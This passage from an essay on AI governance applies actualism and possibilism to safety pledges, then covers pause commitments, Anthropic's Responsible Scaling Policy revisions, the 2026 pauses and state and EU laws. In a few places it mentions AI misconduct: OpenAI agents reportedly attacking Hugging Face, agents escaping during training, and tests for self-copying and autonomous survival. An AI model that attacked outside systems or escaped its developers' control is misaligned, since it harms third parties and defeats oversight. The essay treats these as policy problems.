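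Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Philosophers call this view actualism. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do. They object that, under actualism, he can use his own laziness to escape an obligation. Actualists answer that if he accepts, the review won't get written, which is the worst result.

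AI companies face the professor's choice whenever they plan to release a model now and add a safeguard later. Suppose a company's best option is to release the model and add a monitor by June, its second best is to hold the model back, and its worst is to release it with no monitor. The company has promised monitors three times before and has never finished one. A possibilist would tell it to release the model and build the monitor, while an actualist would tell it not to release the model.

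In the worked example, an actualist would multiply the value of waiting by *w*, the chance that the team does the later work if there is time. If *t* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.4, waiting is worth

> 3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.84

points, which is less than the 1 point from acting now. The possibilist would leave out *w* and wait.

I find this hard to settle when one person is choosing between her own present and future acts. It is easier for a company, because the people who make the plan are often not the ones who must carry it out. An executive who plans a safeguard for 2028 may have left by then, and her successor may face stronger competition. Anthropic made a promise to pause and weakened it within a few years. A possibilist can ignore only failures that the chooser herself could avoid, so even he should take into account what a successor will probably do.

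Douglas Portmore proposes a position between the two, that a person should choose the best course her present intentions can secure. The professor should accept if he could make himself write the review by resolving today to do so, and decline if no such resolution would last. The company can therefore do more than guess at *w*. It can sign a contract now under which an outside firm cuts off access to the model in June unless the monitor is running. A public commitment might also work if breaking it had consequences. If the company refuses every arrangement of this kind, we have a fairly good reason to think that *w* is low.

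### Whether future risks take effort from present harms

AI is already harming people, for example through biased tenant screening and false medical advice, and some critics think that talk of future catastrophe distracts from these harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." If the critics are right, starting early on future dangers delays duties that are already due.

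*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reconstructs, from press articles, the objection that discussing extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, the discussion is a distraction because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

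The paper finds the argument about investment weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's popularity is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives have signed statements about extinction, but so have many academics and others with no commercial interest.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction occurs in people's minds. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes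 and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

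In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary and a little more cautious than their title.

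Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. A larger difficulty is that people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but budgets are limited. A member of parliament may care about tenant screening as much as ever and still give nine of her committee's ten hearings to extinction risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare grants, staff and hearings before and after catastrophic risk became a popular subject, and separate the effect of that popularity from the effect of ChatGPT.

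Knowing when each duty falls due helps to divide a limited budget. If faulty software wrongly refuses someone a flat this week, a remedy in 2030 will not help him, so the duty to correct the error is due now. A danger expected in 2035 justifies spending this year mainly on groundwork and on measures that will soon become impossible. Some of that groundwork also helps people who are being harmed now. For example, an inspector with the power to examine a company's model can test it for both bias and hacking skills. If there is money for only one inspector, the person refused a flat can fairly ask how much of her time will go to problems like his.

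## How promises and laws name the actor, the act and the date

A company that releases a model in March and plans to add a monitor in June can easily find a reason in May not to build it. It is harder to back out if the company announces beforehand what it will do and when, and lets someone else check that it did. One way to do this is to make a conditional commitment, a public promise to take a stated action if a stated event occurs. A legislature can write the same kind of conditional requirement into law, with fines for companies that ignore it.

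### The parts of a conditional commitment

Suppose the engineer's company makes the following promise. If a new model succeeds in more than one in ten attempts to break into a simulated hospital network, the company will stop training it within two days and won't resume until a monitor catches nearly all such attempts. An outside laboratory will run the test each time the total computing power used in training has doubled since the last test. If the company keeps training the model when it should have stopped, it will pay $50 million into a fund for hospital security.

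| Part | In the example | What it adds to a general responsibility for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Success in more than one in ten attempts | A time at which the act is due |
| Measurement | The test, repeated at fixed intervals | The knowledge the company needs to see that the time has come |
| Promised act | Stopping within two days | An identifiable thing to do |
| Judge | The outside laboratory | Someone with no stake in the answer |
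| Penalty | $50 million | A reason to keep the promise when it becomes expensive, and for others to rely on it |

The promise also makes clear who must act, since the company that made it has to keep it. The trigger lets the company avoid much of the dispute about timelines. It doesn't need to know whether the dangerous model will arrive in 2028 or 2045, as long as it tests often enough to notice.

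A company can make a promise with all five parts and still be unable to stop. If it has borrowed heavily and must sell its next model to pay for its data centres, a pause may bankrupt it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. This is a preparatory duty, and the company must meet it long before the trigger.

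A promise also changes the reason for acting, because other people may have relied on it. The duty to keep a promise therefore doesn't automatically end when someone secures the result in another way, unlike the duties that Goodin derives from results.

The judge and the penalty can vary. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop when a model fails a safety test. In the loosest, only public pressure makes them stop. In another, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In a third, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all of the companies pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. With a shared auditor, a careful company may have to stop because a careless rival's model failed, but this also gives it a strong interest in the rival's safety.

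### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A promise to pause is more useful when others believe it. The invented numbers below show what one of two developers gets in another assurance game.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Pausing is therefore better only if

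> 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3.

A company that puts the chance *p* that its rival will pause at 0.5 will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and pausing is worth 2. If the rival then makes a promise that raises *p* to 0.8, the company should pause, because pausing is now worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. A broken promise lowers *p*, both for that rival and for later promises, including those made by other companies.

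Suppose racing against a rival that has paused brings 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2, and pausing is better only if *p* > 2, which is impossible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so someone has to enforce the pause. If inspectors catch a racing company with chance *d* and it pays a fine *F*, racing is worth 3*p* + 2 − *dF*. A company that is sure its rival will pause will pause too only if the expected fine *dF* is above 1. If inspectors catch only half the violations, *F* must be above 2.

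The value of zero for pausing alone is based on the assumption that the company falls behind. A company with a long lead might still be ahead after a pause, so pausing alone could be worth 3 to it. With the first set of numbers, pausing would then be worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = *p* + 3, which is better than racing whatever the rival does. This is roughly the reasoning behind Anthropic's current promise, though its first promise was much broader.

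### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It promised to pause training or delay release if it could build a model before it had the safeguards required for that model's level. The next level covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that could do half of a list of tasks related to copying themselves and surviving on their own. Anthropic would test for this after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch smaller improvements. It built a safety margin into the tests so that they would give a warning before a model became dangerous.

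The policy was weakest on who judged compliance and what the penalty was for a breach. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, its board could amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would only have to explain a breach. But the policy was stricter about competition. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that its models could be allowed to pose a catastrophic risk because other companies' models did. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

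The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

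In February 2026 the company replaced this with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what it will do alone, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
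- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The "highly capable" trigger is demanding, because it requires, roughly, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also still decides whether either situation applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it promises to "strongly consider pausing" in those cases, but an outsider could hardly prove that it had broken this promise.

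### The reasons for the change, and the critics

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument that a rival would build the AI anyway, so Anthropic also needs to show that a careful company makes its rivals safer.

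In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also reports that parts of the old policy had not worked out as it hoped. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because better models had appeared before it ended. Some of the promised acts may also have been impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for a model's weights as "currently not possible".

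*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a further problem with letting the company judge itself. Reaching a threshold could force Anthropic to pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. An outside judge would have been another remedy, though Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its reports.

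Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says such policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out rules that governments could adopt, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause without regulation was never a core goal. He also argues that a rigid promise can force a company to do the wrong thing if it guessed wrongly about the future. If Anthropic paused before anyone could show that the risk was high, he thinks people would probably see it as crying wolf.

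thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that it is better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. His complaint is that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast. When a critic once complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered by quoting the pledge, which the company had printed in bold. Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get this impression, and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

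A company can't fairly gain trust from a prominent pledge and then cite the amendment clause as though everyone had been relying on that. This holds even though Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and perhaps nobody should have taken the pledge as final. Habryka seems correct that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise.

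### Whether the duty lapsed or changed

By its own account, Anthropic was able to pause, unlike the man at the cinema, who could no longer reach his friend by six. It objected that a pause by one company might achieve nothing or might make things worse, so the difference condition was the one that failed.

That condition hadn't clearly failed either, since Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, stopping while careless rivals went on, had not yet arisen. If it did arise, the escape clause in the second version would already have let the company continue. As thezvi points out, the new policy goes further by allowing Anthropic to reach a threshold first. Williams and Freund answer that keeping the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its additional risk was small even when it wasn't. That worry is reasonable, but the new policy doesn't remove it. Anthropic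 can still justify going ahead by comparing its risks with its rivals', though its board and the Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the comparison.

Under the original design, a developer that failed to pause had further duties. Karnofsky quotes an early post by METR, with whom he developed the idea of these policies. The post allowed a developer to continue in some circumstances if rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too dire, because there may be no single point at which the danger becomes clear. His objection supports changing the wording but gives developers little reason to campaign less.

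Version 3.0 keeps a weaker form of the second duty. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying. Williams and Freund argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should push harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the collective action problem.

A duty to seek agreement passes all five tests. Anthropic can afford to lobby, it knows enough about the danger, and governments listen to it. It has said that it can't act alone, so it can't easily claim that organising others is somebody else's job. Agreements take a long time to reach, so it should start now. The duty to pause therefore became a duty to seek agreement, at least where Anthropic has no lead. Anthropic still owes the people who relied on the old pledge an honest account of what they can now expect. But "strive" names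 neither an act nor a date. The company could improve on it by stating which bill it will support, by what date, and what it will do if the bill fails.

Anthropic has since done some of this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that its chief executive now considers such laws insufficient. He wants qualified third parties to test every frontier model for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wants a government agency that can block a dangerous release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

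### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

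Each company chose the trigger after the event and judged for itself when to restart, so these pauses give outsiders little to rely on next time. But they show that a leading developer can stop for some weeks without waiting for its rivals. The zero for pausing alone is therefore too pessimistic for a short pause, though perhaps not for one lasting a year.

On 12 September, between the two OpenAI pauses, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on safety could keep up. He was not asking them to stop training. His plan had three steps, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* separates them by who has to act:

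1. Anthropic alone would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments would cooperate, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

Only the first step is fully a practical duty, because its actor can carry it out alone. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the access is permanent. The evaluators can check whether the company follows its safety practices, examine models during training and report incidents. This improves the measurement and provides something like a judge, but it doesn't provide a trigger, since Anthropic hasn't said which of their findings would make it stop.

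Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes him as saying that more information would come soon. He set no date, so he could not be said to have broken the promise on any particular day. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from release. Holding back releases would do little about dangers inside a company, such as agents that escape during training.

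On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord therefore identifies the companies and what they have agreed to do. Trump called it "morally binding", as is any serious promise, including the pledge Anthropic withdrew. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

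By December 2026, the companies had taken the steps that were easiest to take alone. They had paused some work, and Anthropic had announced access for evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. The list is useful evidence, but only of what Anthropic says it has done.

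The steps that needed a government made less progress. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In November, TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, still described the federal approach as a voluntary partnership rather than a strict industry-wide mandate.

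Breaking a voluntary promise does some harm to a company's reputation. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in the practices. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate to please their new employer. The approach also works only for practices that recruits can see and care about, and a missing auditor's report might not put many of them off.

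### What the laws require

The laws below name the actor, the date and the penalty more precisely than any of these promises do. The numbers of operations measure how much computation is used to train a model.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | By when | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models, with extra duties for those presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model. With systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
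| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026. Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents | From 1 January 2027. Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

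Anthropic supported another transparency measure, Illinois's SB 315. Amodei demands compulsory testing and a power to block releases, which suggests he thinks none of the three state measures goes far enough.

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, much as it would write a voluntary policy, but it is liable if it doesn't follow the framework. The law provides a judge and a penalty that voluntary policies lack. The developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically become enforceable.

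The size of the fine matters too. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If releasing a model a month early brings in $50 million, a single Californian fine is too small to deter the company, though bad publicity might.

The Californian and New York laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. The EU AI Act comes closest to a compulsory pause, because it lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power concerns models on the European market, so it would do little about a model that a company uses only internally. California's law covers that case better, because it also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state.

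The thresholds do not fully cover the harm the engineer fears. Suppose someone uses her model to shut down one hospital, three patients die, and the damage comes to $200 million. That is well below California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, but the incident is reported only after the patients have died.

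None of these laws makes anyone responsible for dealing with the industry's combined pace, mass unemployment caused by AI, or a few companies' growing power over the economy. A developer can comply with every rule and still add a little to all three. Legislators may leave such effects out because the effects are hard to define, but priorities also play a part. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* examined the documents leading up to the Commission's 2021 proposal and found that competition was the main value, the perspective was technical and short-term, and artificial general intelligence gradually disappeared from the discussion. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models after that proposal, so the study is a better guide to how effects drop out of a law than to what the final Act covers.

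### Whether legal duties replace moral ones

Some people worry that once the law lists a company's duties, its managers will stop asking whether they have others. For example, a lawyer might confirm that the framework is online and the report is complete without anyone asking whether the model is safe.

There is some evidence that penalties can have this effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as the price of extra time. An AI company could treat a $1 million fine the same way.

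Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which could support the worry, but neither the company nor Karnofsky gives the law as a reason. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he began before California had the law. Anthropic's policy also still contains a good deal that SB 53 doesn't require.

Legal duties can make some moral duties more definite without covering everything they require. On Goodin's account, a company responsible for what its model does to hospitals must still make sure that some process is protecting them. If the legally required test misses an obvious fault, passing the test does not fulfil that responsibility. The law can also make a moral duty easier to fulfil. A developer that would pause if its rivals did may have little reason to stop today, but it would have a very good reason if a regulator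 could stop them all.

The objection is strongest against laws that combine paperwork with small fines, because these let managers feel they have finished without changing much of what they do. A bigger fine would help. So would requiring a named executive to sign a statement explaining why the model is safe enough to release, because she would then find it harder to leave the question to her lawyers.
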